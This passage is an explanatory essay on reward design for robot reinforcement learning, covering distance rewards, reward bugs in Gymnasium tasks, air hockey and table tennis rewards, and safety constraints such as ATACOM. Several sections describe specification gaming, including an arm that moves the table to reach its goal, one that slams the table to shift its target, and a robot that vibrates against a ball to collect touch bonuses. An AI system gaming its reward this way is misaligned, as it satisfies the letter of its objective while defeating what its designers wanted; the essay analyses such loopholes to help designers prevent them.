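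Andrychowicz and colleagues then replaced the sparse reward with distance rewards of the form

r = λ|g − s|ᵖ − |g − s′|ᵖ

where g is the goal, s is the object's position before the action and s′ is its position afterwards. Setting λ to 0 or 1 and p to 1 or 2 gives four rewards.

| λ | p | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Minus the distance to the goal |
| 0 | 2 | Minus the squared distance |
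| 1 | 1 | Reduction in the distance |
| 1 | 2 | Reduction in the squared distance |

With λ = 1, moving the box away loses as much reward as moving it closer gains, as in potential-based shaping.

DDPG solved none of the three tasks with any of these rewards, with or without HER, though the negative squared distance worked best. Andrychowicz and colleagues also tried rescaling the distances to the range of the sparse reward, capping large distances and adding a term to draw the gripper towards the object, but none of these changes led to successful training.

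One suggested problem with distance rewards is the large gap between them and the success measure. Another is that they penalise moving the box the wrong way, which can discourage exploration. In some of the experiments, the arm learned not to touch the box at all.

### Why a reward with the right optimum can fail to teach

Both explanations concern policies that are still far from optimal, as every policy is at the start of training. The examples below are illustrative and do not use the experiment's data.

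Suppose one policy always leaves the box 8 cm from the goal, while another puts it exactly on the goal in half of the episodes and leaves it 20 cm away in the rest. If success means finishing within 7 cm of the goal, the first policy never succeeds and the second succeeds half the time. But the first has a smaller average final distance, 8 cm against 10 cm, and the gap is wider for the average squared distance, 64 cm² against 200 cm². If the box reaches its resting place early in the episode, the first policy therefore scores higher under all four distance rewards despite succeeding less often, although a policy that always put the box on the goal would still rank first.

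The arm that avoids the box follows from similar arithmetic. Let the box be a distance D from the goal, and let the arm knock it a distance r at an angle θ from the correct direction. The new squared distance is

D² + r² − 2Dr cos θ

When the direction of a knock is random, the last term averages zero, so the squared distance rises by r² on average. A box that starts 20 cm away has a squared distance of 400 cm², and a random 10 cm knock raises the average to 500 cm². An arm that can't yet aim therefore gets more reward on average by leaving the box alone.

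Knocking a box a distance r brings it closer to a goal at distance D only if cos θ is greater than r/(2D), where θ is the angle between the knock and the goal direction. For a box 20 cm from the goal, a 10 cm knock has to be within about 75 degrees of the goal direction, and a 30 cm knock within about 41 degrees. If the box is only 5 cm from the goal, no 10 cm knock can bring it closer. Once the arm has learned to keep away from the box, it no longer gets the experience it could use to learn to aim.

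Rewarding reductions in squared distance doesn't remove the problem, because leaving the box untouched then earns 0 and a random 10 cm knock earns −100 cm² on average. Under the sparse reward, a bad knock doesn't lower the reward when the box is already outside the tolerance, because the arm gets −1 per step either way. HER also turns the bad knock into an example of how to move the box to where it ended up.

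A scripted comparison would not reveal this problem, just as it would not for the arm that never stacks its brick, because a scripted push to the goal scores higher than leaving the box untouched. The problem is that clumsy attempts score lower on average than either.

A follow-up experiment showed that distance rewards do not always fail. In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) trained DDPG on slightly revised versions of the tasks. With HER, DDPG could now learn from dense rewards (rewards that give feedback at every step), although it did best with sparse ones. Without HER, it usually learned more easily from dense rewards. The current version of the pushing task, which the Farama Foundation maintains, still offers both kinds, and its dense reward is minus the distance to the goal. If the 2018 experiment used that formula, the arm learned something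 from a reward that had failed completely a year earlier, so the formula alone cannot explain the earlier failure.

Plappert and colleagues give two reasons why sparse rewards still worked better with HER. With sparse rewards, the critic is easier to train because it only has to distinguish successful states from failed ones, instead of predicting a complicated function of distances and angles. A dense reward also favours one strategy over others. For instance, a robot hand rotating a block may need a good grip first, but a reward for closeness to the final position favours turning the block at once.

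Relabelling has a weakness too. Plappert and colleagues give the example of an action that sends the agent to a random state and ends the episode. In hindsight, that action always looks perfect for reaching whichever state the agent landed in. They had not seen this cause problems in practice.

### When the hand and the object part company

Many pushing rewards also have a reach term for the distance between hand and object. In *Pusher*, a typical example from the Gymnasium library, an arm has 100 steps to push a cylinder to a goal. The reward at each step is minus the cylinder's distance to the goal, minus half the fingertip's distance to the cylinder, minus 0.1 times the squared size of the action.

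The Farama Foundation's *Pusher* documentation describes the second reward term as the distance from the fingertip to the object (a cylinder), but the formula beside it uses the target's position instead of the object's. Code written from the formula would reward the robot for moving its fingertip to the target, whether or not it brought the object along.

In pushing, the two distance terms are compatible because the fingertip can stay beside the cylinder all the way to the goal. In striking, the ball has to leave the hand. The Striker task, from Gymnasium's predecessor OpenAI Gym, has a seven-jointed arm that hits a ball towards a goal in episodes of 200 steps. Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019), in *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, give its reward as

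r = −3‖ball − goal‖ − 0.1‖action‖² − 0.5‖ball − hand‖²

Once the hand has hit the ball, the last term uses the point of contact instead of the hand's position, presumably to avoid penalising the arm for not chasing the ball. But the point of contact is fixed, so the term now penalises the ball's movement away from it.

To see whether this matters, suppose the goal is 1 m from the point of contact and the ball comes to rest x metres along the line between them. Let w be the weight of the last term. Leaving out the action penalty, the penalty per step is

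3(1 − x) + wx²

Moving the resting place slightly further from the point of contact improves the first term by 3 per metre and worsens the second by 2wx per metre. The two effects balance at x = 1.5/w. At the published weight of 0.5, the balance point is 3 m, well past the goal, so every centimetre towards the goal still increases the reward. Beyond the goal both terms get worse, so the goal is the best resting place. If w exceeds 1.5, the balance point is short of the goal.

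| Weight w | Best resting place | Penalty per step there | Penalty per step at the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 m (the goal) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 m (the goal) | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 m | 1.88 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 m | 2.25 | 3.00 |
| 6 | 0.25 m | 2.63 | 6.00 |

A designer could easily cross this threshold by accident. If an untrained arm is slow to find the ball, the obvious fix is to increase the weight on the reward term that draws the hand towards it. Raising that weight from 0.5 to 2 would probably speed up the approach, but the arm would also learn to hit the ball too softly.

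The safe range also depends on the distance to the goal. For a goal D metres from the point of contact, the limit is w = 1.5/D, so the published weight would be too high for goals more than 3 m away. If the last term used the plain distance instead of its square, the ball's best resting place would be the goal for any weight below 3. The benchmark's code may differ from the printed formula on such details, so anyone changing the weights should check the code first.

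The fault would be visible in the trajectories. Above the limit, the best resting place for the ball is 1.5/w from the point of contact, wherever the goal is. With a weight w of 2, a well-trained arm would send the ball 0.75 m towards the goal whether the goal was 1 m or 2 m away. An arm that had merely learned badly would be more likely to miss by varying amounts.

The final distance between ball and goal would reveal the problem, but the return wouldn't, because the short shot earns the most. Zhou and colleagues used the final distance as their success measure and varied the ball's mass and damping (how quickly it slows down). A policy trained with a single kind of ball left unfamiliar balls an average of 1.66 m from the goal. Their method, which first makes a few test movements to find out how the ball behaves, reduced this to 0.16 m.

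A simple fix is to switch off the last term at contact. The hand is then at the ball, so the term is already close to zero and the reward doesn't jump. Replacing the term with a bonus for every touch would be riskier. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists a football robot that was given such a bonus and learned to vibrate against the ball.

### Reward bugs in a standard library

Code can also implement a well-designed reward incorrectly. Version 5 of Gymnasium's robot tasks fixed several such errors in Pusher and in Reacher, a simpler task in which a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target.

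In both tasks, according to Farama Foundation's *Reacher* and the Pusher documentation, the code had calculated the distance rewards from the state before the physics step, so each movement affected them one step late. Over a whole episode this changes little, because apart from the first and last states, the delay only multiplies the distance rewards by γ. With γ = 0.99, that makes the action penalty about 1 per cent heavier relative to the distance rewards. But a learner that considered only the immediate reward would have learned to keep still, since its choice of action could affect only the action penalty.

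The code also logged the action penalty without multiplying it by its weight of 0.1, so the logged penalty was ten times the real one. In Pusher, the log omitted the term for the distance between fingertip and object. A designer who used the log to find out why an arm moved too little could have blamed the action penalty even though it was small. Comparing the sum of the logged terms with the reward would have exposed both errors.

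Pusher also had a physics fault, because the cylinder was less dense than air. In the discussion thread *Problems with Collisions in Pusher-v4*, a user was advised to switch to version 5.

Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments* lists similar corrections in other tasks. One reward was meant for robots that were "healthy", which for a walking robot typically means upright, but robots received it on every step regardless. Correcting this made learning faster. A penalty for contact forces had always been zero. Reading the formula would not have revealed that error, but changing the penalty's weight would have, because the reward would have stayed the same.

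### The arm that moved the table

The sparse reward avoids the problems of distance terms, but its quality still depends on how success is defined. In one example from Krakovna's (2018) collection, *Specification gaming examples in AI*, an arm was trained with HER to slide a block to a target position on a table, but it reached the goal by moving the table.

The entry cites a 2018 bug report by a user named Chopra about FetchPush-v0, the first public version of the pushing task. The entry summarises this one user's report in a single sentence, with no count of how often the behaviour occurred, so it is weaker evidence than a published experiment. Andrychowicz and colleagues report only a mixture of pushing and rolling in their version of the task.

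The behaviour does fit the reward, however. Plappert and colleagues define the goal as a position in space, and the arm earns the maximum reward whenever the block is within 5 cm of it, regardless of how the block got there. If the simulated table can move, moving the table with the block on it earns the same reward as pushing the block across the surface. The designers presumably assumed the table was fixed, so they had no reason to mention it in the reward.

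*Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) tells a similar story, quoted in O'Reilly's *Hindsight experience replay*, about a friend's simulated arm that had to reach a point above a table. The code defined that point relative to the table, which was not anchored, so the policy learned to move the target by slamming the table hard. This arm moved the goal, whereas the arm in the first case moved the object by moving the table.

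Fixing the table to the simulator's floor closes both loopholes. If the table must be movable, the designer can penalize moving it and include its position in the success measure. Measuring the block's position relative to the table would stop the arm from carrying the block to its goal by moving the table, but the arm might still jerk the table out from under the block.

Tasks without a table can also contain errors about what a position or speed is measured relative to. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) examined simulated robot tasks written by AI agents and found some in which a walking robot's speed relative to its own body could be counted as its speed in a fixed direction. The two speeds are the same until the robot turns, after which it can earn the full reward for forward progress while walking the wrong way.

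## Hitting a puck in air hockey

Air hockey rewards usually combine a reward for scoring with terms for approaching the puck well, hitting it fast and getting it near the goal. The reward for the hitting task in MushroomRL, an open-source reinforcement learning library, is short enough that one can compare scripted behaviours by hand before any training.

In this task, a simulated arm slides a mallet across the table to hit the puck into the opposite goal. The puck normally starts 1.43 m from the goal. An episode lasts up to 120 steps, and the discount factor γ is 0.99.

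### The terms of the reward

Until the arm hits the puck, the reward per step in MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.pybullet_envs.air_hockey.hit* is

exp(−8(d − 0.08)) × cos²θ

where d is the distance in metres between the centres of mallet and puck. They touch at about 8 cm, so the distance factor is 1 at contact, 0.45 when the mallet is 10 cm further back and 0.09 at 30 cm. The angle θ is between the line from mallet to puck and the line from puck to goal. A mallet directly behind the puck gets the full reward, one that is 45 degrees off gets half, and one beside or in front of the puck gets nothing. The code also accepts alignment for a bank shot off the side wall, if that gives a higher value.

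After the hit, the reward per step depends on v, the puck's velocity along the length of the table:

0.5 + v⁴/2, up to a maximum of 2.5

| Puck velocity | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.53 |
| 1.0 m/s | 1.00 |
| 1.2 m/s | 1.54 |
| 1.41 m/s or more | 2.50 |

The agent earns a further bonus at every step while the puck is in the last 28 cm before the goal line. The bonus is about 40 on the centre line, 24 at 10 cm to the side and 5 at 20 cm. A goal earns 200 and ends the episode. Large actions also incur a tiny penalty.

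The code counts the puck as hit once it moves faster than 0.1 m/s, a test the programmer described as "Kinda bad" in a comment. The puck then counts as hit for the rest of the episode, so even an accidental nudge ends the approach reward for that episode.

### Four trajectories scored by hand

A reward of 1 per step from step 10 to the end of the episode has a discounted total of 100 × (0.99¹⁰ − 0.99¹²⁰), or 60.5. The same method gives the other returns. The table leaves out the action penalty and the first ten steps, which can add at most 10.

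| Trajectory | Reward | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Hover directly behind the puck, almost touching it, from step 10 | 1 per step | 60 |
| Tap the puck slowly at step 10 | 0.5 per step | 30 |
| Strike hard at step 10 and score at step 60 | 2.5 per step, then 200 | 199, plus the near-goal bonus |
| Strike hard backwards at step 10 | 2.5 per step | 151 if the speed lasts |

These are calculations from the code. They show which behaviour the reward favours, not what any trained arm did.

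They also depend on some assumptions. By default, a step lasts 1/240 of a second and an episode lasts only half a second, so a puck hit at step 10 would need to travel at almost 7 m/s to score by step 60. The table assumes four physics steps per action, which the code allows. An episode then lasts two seconds, and the scoring puck travels at a more reasonable 1.7 m/s. The slow tap case also assumes that the puck keeps drifting, because the episode ends if the puck's speed falls below 0.01 m/s after the hit.

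Scoring rightly earns far more than hovering, but the backward strike reveals a mistake in the reward. A fourth power is positive whether v is positive or negative, so a puck flying towards the robot's own goal earns as much as one flying towards the opponent's. A backward strike overtakes hovering after 31 steps, but only if the puck keeps its speed through at least one rebound, because at 1.41 m/s it reaches the wall behind the robot before then. If the puck goes into the robot's own goal instead, the episode ends with a return of about 46 and no penalty.

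An arm may never discover the extra reward for hitting the puck backwards, because the alignment term rewards it for putting the mallet behind the puck, where a hit sends the puck forwards. A simple fix is to replace any negative velocity with zero. A puck moving backwards would then earn the arm only 0.5 per step, the same as a slow tap.

Hovering creates a different problem, similar to the one with the arm that held its brick. A puck moving at less than 1 m/s yields less reward per step than hovering, unless it reaches the area near the goal. If each attempt either scores as in the table or ends as a slow tap, then without the near-goal bonus the arm has to score in about 18 per cent of attempts before trying yields more reward than hovering. The bonus adds roughly 225 to a central shot at 1.7 m/s, which lowers the threshold to about 8 per cent.

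The code adds the bonus at every step, though, so a puck that crosses the last 28 cm slowly collects more of it. With the bonus included, a central shot at 1.4 m/s has a return of about 450 and one at 3 m/s only about 350. The designers included a term for speed, so they presumably didn't want the faster shot to have a lower return. Adding the bonus only once, when the puck crosses a line near the goal, would remove the advantage of arriving slowly.

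### How to pay for a fast puck

*Learning Control for Air Hockey Striking using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taitler and Shimkin, 2017) avoided both problems by ending the episode as soon as the robot struck the puck. The simulated robot moved a mallet in two directions and had to hit a stationary puck to the centre of the goal. The reward for a strike had three parts: a fixed amount for hitting the puck, the square of the puck's speed towards the target, and an amount for accuracy. The speed reward kept the sign of the velocity, so a puck hit away from the target at 2 m/s earned −4 instead of 4. The accuracy reward was constant within a window around the target and decayed exponentially outside it. Each step also had a small penalty to encourage a quick strike.

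Some of their training runs still failed, with returns falling to −150, exactly the time penalty for a full episode of 150 steps. The agent was switching between two opposite actions, which cancelled out and left the mallet still.

Almost any other behaviour would have earned more, so the reward did not cause the failure. For example, driving the mallet into a wall ended the episode with no penalty beyond the one for elapsed time, so a crash after 20 steps would have earned −20. Taitler and Shimkin kept the reward and changed the learning algorithm. In about one episode in ten, a crude controller drove the mallet straight at the puck, which gave the algorithm examples of contact. They also gradually lengthened the interval between updates of the network that supplied the algorithm's learning targets. The new version learned nearly optimal strikes, and its performance no longer collapsed.

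Other designers give a reward at every step in proportion to the puck's speed. This mostly rewards the distance the puck travels rather than how hard it is hit. A puck moving twice as fast yields twice the reward per step but covers a given distance in half as many steps, so without discounting the total is the same.

Ambrosini, Blakowski and colleagues (2026) used such a term safely in *Training slow silicon neurons to control extremely fast robots*. They trained a simulated arm whose decisions came from a neuromorphic chip, a processor with circuits that imitate neurons. While the mallet touched the puck, the reward per step was 0.2 times the puck's forward velocity. At 50 steps per second, this came to 10 for each metre the mallet pushed the puck forward, however fast the puck moved, and pushing it back lost the same amount. Success added 20 and each remaining step subtracted 0.1, so the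 arm could not gain much by pushing the puck around.

The arm succeeded in more than 98 per cent of episodes after about 1,300 training episodes with varied puck positions and speeds. It had only two movements to choose from, and success meant driving the puck past a line with some forward speed, not scoring a goal. The reward was given for the same event, so a mistake in how the designers defined that event would not have shown up in the success rate.

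The fourth power in MushroomRL favours faster shots over a given distance, up to the cap of 1.41 m/s. A signed version would keep this advantage without rewarding backward strikes.

### Staged rewards in the Robot Air Hockey Challenge

*A Retrospective on the Robot Air Hockey Challenge* (Liu, Günster and colleagues, 2024) describes how different designs fared on the same tasks in a 2023 competition. Each team controlled a simulated Kuka arm with seven joints. In the qualifying stage, the arm had to score against a moving opponent ("hit"), stop an incoming puck ("defend") and move a puck from the edge to a good shooting position ("prepare"). The organisers tested each entry for 1,000 episodes per task, in a simulator with disturbances that the teams' version lacked.

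| Entry | Approach | Hit | Defend | Prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AiRLIHockey | Mostly planning | 54.9% | 84.5% | 90.3% |
| Air-HocKIT | Five policies with their own rewards | 52.2% | 79.0% | 68.6% |
| RL3_polimi | Learned policies and tuned rules | 22.7% | 61.6% | 36.2% |
| SpaceR | One policy with a sparse reward | 14.4% | 47.8% | 47.8% |

Air-HocKIT's hitting reward had three stages. Before contact, the reward was the arm's speed towards the puck, in metres per second. After contact, it was 10 times the puck's speed, and for a goal it was 2,000 plus 5,000 times the puck's speed.

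The approach stage has the same gap as the bicycle reward, since moving away from the puck is not penalised. An arm could shuttle back and forth, moving towards the puck at 1 m/s half the time. With the team's γ of 0.99, this would earn about 50 in total, however long it went on. A goal at 1 m/s earns 7,000, or about 2,560 after discounting if it comes at step 100, so an arm that has learned to score would gain nothing from the loophole. The formula for the second stage also ignores the puck's direction, although the description refers to its velocity along the table. Again, the reward for a goal is large enough to outweigh the mistake.

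For some shots, the mallet first had to move around behind the puck. Air-HocKIT's learning algorithm struggled to discover this sequence, and a large final reward could not solve this exploration problem. The team therefore stopped trying to teach this preparation for pucks far from the robot's own goal. Instead, the policy received a reward of 3,000 for sending the puck well into the opponent's half, which at least avoided a penalty for holding it too long.

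RL3_polimi based its hitting reward on a triangle with the puck at one corner and the opponent's goal area on the opposite side. After the hit, a puck inside the triangle earned 10 per step plus its speed, while a puck outside it lost reward according to how far its direction was off. This made direction matter much more than speed. Over 1.4 m at 50 steps per second, a shot at 2 m/s would earn 12 per step for 35 steps, or 420, and a shot at 0.5 m/s would earn 10.5 per step for 140 steps, or 1,470. The reward would favour slow shots if episodes ended when the puck scored, but the organisers counted a goal as a success only above a minimum speed. Liu and colleagues do not say whether this contributed to the team's low hitting score. They emphasise instead that small changes to the controller's parameters could greatly increase its safety violations.

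The winning entry used a planner to choose its shots instead of learning them from a reward. The planner weighed the probability of scoring against the puck's expected speed at the goal line, and a neural network learned to reproduce its choices quickly. The planner sometimes chose bank shots because the arm could swing the mallet faster in those directions without exceeding its joint limits. This was a surprising result of favouring speed, but it was not reward hacking, since a fast bank shot is a good way to score.

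### Paying only for the score

SpaceR's entry avoided most of these problems by rewarding only events that affected the match. In *Learning to Play Air Hockey with Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Orsula (2024) used DreamerV3 to train a single policy to play the whole game. DreamerV3 learns a model of the game and improves the policy on play sequences the model predicts. Orsula tried three sets of reward weights.

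| Strategy | Score a goal | Concede a goal | Commit a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | +2/3 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Aggressive | +1 | −1 | −1/3 |
| Defensive | 0 | −1 | −1/3 |

In the competition, a robot commits a fault if it leaves the puck on its side of the table for more than 15 seconds, and three faults cost a point, so the aggressive weights are the ones that match the real scoring. But with these weights, the agents kept the mallet near the centre of the table and lunged for the puck. This left their goal exposed, and they conceded goals, especially against unfamiliar opponents.

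The balanced weights make the agent more cautious. If a risky move leads to either a goal scored or a goal conceded, equal weights make it worthwhile when the chance of scoring is above 50 per cent, while the balanced weights require a chance above 60 per cent. Equal weights matched the score exactly but were less useful for training than weights that deliberately undervalued goals scored, probably because the agent's training opponents punished its risks less often than new opponents did.

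With the defensive weights, the agent still has a reason to score, even though a goal earns no reward. Each episode ends at a goal or a fault, so scoring ends the episode before the opponent can score.

Orsula also found that the return against a single opponent can be misleading. An agent trained only against the organisers' baseline beat it by an average of 14.5 goals to 0.1. An agent that trained against earlier versions of itself, a method called self-play, beat the baseline by only 6.1 to 0.2. But when the two agents played each other, the self-play agent won by 14.3 to 0.7. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) uses self-play for two Franka arms that face each other across an air hockey table. The first arm to score two goals wins the match.

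Training with the sparse reward took 100 million simulation steps, equivalent to about 23 days of continuous play. *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that in a simpler two-dimensional version of the game, no policy learned until the reward included the squared distance between puck and target. Andrychowicz and colleagues found the opposite for their sliding puck.

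The sparse reward also included no term for how the arm moved. Orsula describes the resulting motion as chaotic enough to raise safety concerns. For the physical robot, the team smoothed the policy's commands with a moving average, which made play safe but slowed the robot's reactions.

### Penalties for dangerous movement

Researchers usually address rough motion by adding another reward term. In *Robot Air Hockey*, Chuck, Qi and colleagues (2024) built air hockey tasks for simulators and a physical UR5e arm, and added reward terms to discourage jittering and twisting. Such motion can trigger the arm's emergency stop, which protects the robot and people nearby. Emergency stops were still one of the main obstacles on the physical robot. Some policies repeated cycles of actions that caused damaging vibrations, while others changed direction so abruptly that the arm exceeded its acceleration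 limits.

Penalties have two weaknesses here. If a penalty is too small, the robot can learn to accept it in exchange for a larger reward. In Air-HocKIT's hitting reward, an extra 0.1 m/s at the goal line is worth 500, so a penalty below 500 would not deter the arm from exceeding a joint limit if doing so gained that much speed. If a penalty is very large, an arm that still moves clumsily may learn to avoid the puck.

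The other weakness is that a policy learns to avoid penalties only in situations like those in its training. Liu and colleagues conclude from the competition that policies trained with penalties can fail catastrophically in unfamiliar situations even when they stay within the limits in familiar ones.

The organisers did not let teams trade safety against goals in this way. They gave robots penalty points for leaving the table area, breaking joint limits and computing too slowly, then sorted them into three safety levels. A robot at a safer level than its opponent won the match whatever the score. In the first round, Air-HocKIT outscored a team called AJoy 57 to 2 but lost, because a fault in its program had led to 238.5 penalty points, against AJoy's 40. After the fault was repaired, Air-HocKIT won their second match 94 to 1.

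### Building the limits into the actions

A hard constraint prevents forbidden movements instead of penalizing them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024) developed a four-step method called ATACOM that changes what the policy's actions mean.

1. An engineer writes each limit as a quantity that must not rise above zero. If the elbow must stay 25 cm above the table, the quantity is 0.25 minus its height in metres.
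2. The method adds a slack variable equal to the remaining margin. If the elbow is 40 cm up, the quantity is −0.15 and the slack is 0.15, so they sum to zero.
3. From a model of how the robot moves, the method calculates every direction of motion that keeps these sums at zero.
4. The policy chooses only among those directions.

As the elbow nears its limit, the permitted downward motion shrinks towards zero, while the arm can still move sideways or up. Even a random action is safe if the model is accurate, so the robot can explore without breaking the limits. A penalty, by contrast, has an effect only after the robot has broken a limit.

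For air hockey, the method enforced 21 limits on the joints, the mallet and the height of the wrist and elbow. That left the reward free to deal with the game. It had three terms:

- **Approach:** 10 times any reduction in the smallest distance so far between mallet and puck.
- **Speed:** 1.5 times the puck's forward velocity at each step in the opponent's half.
- **Final position:** at the end of the episode, 1.5 minus the puck's distance from the goal in metres, divided by 1 − γ.

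The approach term cannot reward hovering or moving back and forth, because the arm earns it only by getting closer than it has been before in that episode. Dividing the final term by 1 − γ makes it equal to receiving the same amount at every step forever. With γ = 0.99, a puck in the goal earns 150, so the arm loses no reward by ending the episode early.

A policy trained in simulation scored on 87 per cent of attempts in simulation but only 12 per cent on the physical table, mainly because small differences in how the arm and puck moved spoiled its aim. Liu and colleagues then trained it on the physical robot for 3,000 episodes, or about 24 hours. Its success rate fell at first but ended at 71 per cent, with almost no violations in the evaluations. A planning program for the same robot scored on 30 per cent of attempts. Each figure comes from 100 shots, so the improvement is too large to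 be due to chance.

The policy hit the puck at an average of 0.97 m/s, against 1.23 m/s for the planner. In the last stage of training, its accuracy rose while its speed fell slightly. Liu and colleagues explain that the reward had only a small bonus for speed, and a calculation supports this. Over the last metre to the goal, at 50 steps per second and with γ = 0.99, the speed term adds about 59 for a puck at 0.97 m/s and 62 for one at 1.23 m/s. A faster puck also brings the final reward sooner, but a hard shot that misses loses much more reward than the extra speed can add. The reward therefore favoured accuracy over speed, while the constraints kept the arm safe.

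A more accurate simulator can reduce the need for practice on the physical robot. A team at the University of British Columbia trained an air hockey robot entirely in a detailed digital copy of the table. According to Engineers Ireland's *the robot expert in air hockey that learns to beat people*, the robot then gave a human opponent a real challenge straight away.

### Choosing between penalties and constraints

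RL3_polimi's competition results allow a rough comparison of controllers with and without ATACOM. The team used penalties for all its tasks but added ATACOM only for its learned policies, including the one for defending. That policy received 1.5 penalty points in 1,000 episodes, while the team's rule-based controllers received 329 for preparing and 920 for hitting. Hitting is more dangerous because it involves faster movement, but AiRLIHockey and Air-HocKIT had no comparable gap between defending and hitting.

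The organisers' own policy, constrained by ATACOM, collected few penalty points but scored in only 18.4 per cent of hitting episodes. ATACOM also depends on an accurate model of the robot. When Liu and colleagues overstated the arm's maximum speed in simulation, the policy commanded movements that the arm could not make and broke more limits. When they understated it, the policy broke fewer limits but hit weaker shots. RL3_polimi's first version of ATACOM repeatedly exceeded the joint speed limits, so the team had to control acceleration instead.

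ATACOM also looks only one step ahead, so it can leave a robot trapped between moving obstacles with no safe action. Someone also has to specify each limit in advance. Penalties need no model and can express preferences without a sharp boundary, such as smoother motion. The evidence favours constraints over penalties for limits that the robot must never break and that an engineer can calculate from its position and speed.

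*Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models* (2025) tested Octo, a general-purpose robot policy, after training it to imitate air hockey shots. Octo violated the safety limits badly, even though all the demonstrations were safe. With an ATACOM layer correcting its commands, it was safer and scored more often, and its success rate rose steadily with further training. The follow-up, *Towards Safe Robot Foundation Models Using Inductive Biases* (2025), used 500 shots from a planner only to improve performance and relied on the ATACOM layer for safety.

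*Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an addition to a version of ATACOM that learns its constraints. In a planar air hockey task, the addition improved learning at a similar level of safety when the policy controlled velocity, but had no clear effect when the policy controlled acceleration.

*Constraints as Rewards* (2025) goes further and defines the whole task through constraints, with no separate reward to maximise. The learning algorithm adjusts the relative weights of the constraints, so the designer doesn't have to tune them by hand. But the designer still has to choose the constraints, and a robot can satisfy badly chosen constraints and still fail the task, just as it can with a badly chosen reward.

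## Returning a table tennis ball

A table tennis robot has about half a second to meet a moving ball, whereas an air hockey robot can often choose when to strike. Many strokes will return the ball, so designers reward the outcome, a ball that lands on the opponent's side. They often also reward style, such as smooth motion, a sensible choice between forehand and backhand, or a low return that is hard to attack. Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG* that one team at the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games wanted its robot to play like a human as well as return the ball. Rewards for outcome and style can conflict, and a robot may satisfy one at the expense of the other.

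### Penalties that smooth the stroke

Gao, Graesser and colleagues (2020) published the most detailed record of this conflict in *Robotic Table Tennis with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their work is now dated, because they worked only in simulation, without spin or air resistance, and a physical robot has since beaten professional players. But they tested many versions of their reward and reported the failures along with the successes.

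The robot was a six-jointed arm on two rails, which let it move across and behind the table. The policy set the speeds of all eight axes 100 times a second. In each episode, the robot faced a single ball and received a reward of 1 for hitting it and another 1 for landing it on the opponent's side. The main learning algorithm was evolutionary search, which makes small random changes to the policy network, plays whole episodes with each version, and shifts the network towards the changes that scored best.

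With balls thrown mostly to the forehand side, this simple reward led to successful returns in 89 per cent of tests. Gao and colleagues then added penalties to make the motion smoother and keep it within the robot's limits. In the table, jerk measures how quickly acceleration changes, and lower jerk and speed mean gentler motion.

| Reward | Success | Jerk | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit and landing only | 89% | 4.0 | 3.4 |
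| Plus penalties for collisions and turning the base too far back | 87% | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| Plus those, and penalties for a low paddle and nearing joint limits | 91% | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Plus penalties for collisions, base rotation, low paddle, speed, acceleration and jerk | 96% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Plus all the penalties | 90% | 2.9 | 2.9 |

The best set of penalties reduced jerk by about a third and speed by about 18 per cent while raising success to 96 per cent. With only the penalty for nearing a joint limit added, to make the full set, success was 90 per cent. Perhaps some good strokes bring a joint close to its limit. The difference may also be due to chance in training, because the paper gives one result for each reward. Gao and colleagues conclude that the penalties improved style with little or no loss of success.

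That conclusion holds for their best learner but not for weaker ones. They also tried a simpler network and PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

| Learner | Balls | Success without penalties | Success with all penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary search | Forehand | 89% | 90% |
| Evolutionary search, simpler network | Forehand | 67% | 46% |
| PPO, medium network | Forehand | 70% | 50% |
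| Evolutionary search | Whole table | 39% | 48% |
| PPO, medium network | Whole table | 21% | 4% |

With penalties, the smallest PPO network's success rate on forehand balls rose from 22 to 33 per cent. On the whole table, however, its success rate fell from 18 to 1 per cent, and the share of balls it hit fell from 89 to 52 per cent. As with the air hockey penalties, a robot that can't yet play well may get more reward by moving gently than by trying to reach the ball.

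Smoothing the policy's commands with a filter lowered its success rate. On forehand balls, one filter reduced jerk from 2.9 to 2.0 and success from 90 to 79 per cent. On the whole table, success was 8 per cent with the same filter and 48 per cent without it. A filter smooths every movement, whereas a penalty for abrupt movement still lets the policy move abruptly when a difficult ball is worth the penalty.

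### A success rate that hid half the table

In a series of whole-table tests with all the penalties, one policy returned 11.8 per cent of balls after 15,000 updates, which could be mistaken for an early stage of learning. Gao and colleagues split the result by where the ball landed and found 23.6 per cent success on the forehand side and 0.8 per cent on the backhand side. Video confirmed that the robot played only forehands, a problem that could not be seen in the overall success rate.

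The hit rate did little to reveal the robot's poor returns on the backhand side, because the robot still touched 81 per cent of balls there. It could get the paddle to them, but not at the angle and speed needed to send them back over the net. Each touch earned a reward of 1, so the policy still had a reason to reach for balls it couldn't return.

A policy that returned every forehand and no backhands would score about 50 per cent overall, the same as one that returned half the balls on each side. The first policy needs a new stroke and the second needs more precision, so a designer who sees only the average can't tell what to fix.

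For comparison, Gao and colleagues combined separate forehand and backhand policies, using a fixed rule to choose between them from the ball's predicted landing point. This system returned 94 per cent of balls. It would almost certainly score higher on the outcome reward than the forehand-only policy, which suggests that the learning algorithm caused the failure. The algorithm kept improving the forehand because early attempts at a backhand would have replaced successful forehands.

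The exact percentages may be unreliable, because the same paper elsewhere gives 48 per cent success for what appears to be the same set-up and does not explain the difference. The imbalance between the two sides is better supported, since it also appeared in the video.

### Rewards for choosing the right stroke

To encourage both strokes, Gao and colleagues defined a reference pose for the forehand and another for the backhand. They then tested three rewards for using the pose that suited the ball. The rewards below are for a ball on the forehand side; for a ball on the backhand side, the two poses are swapped.

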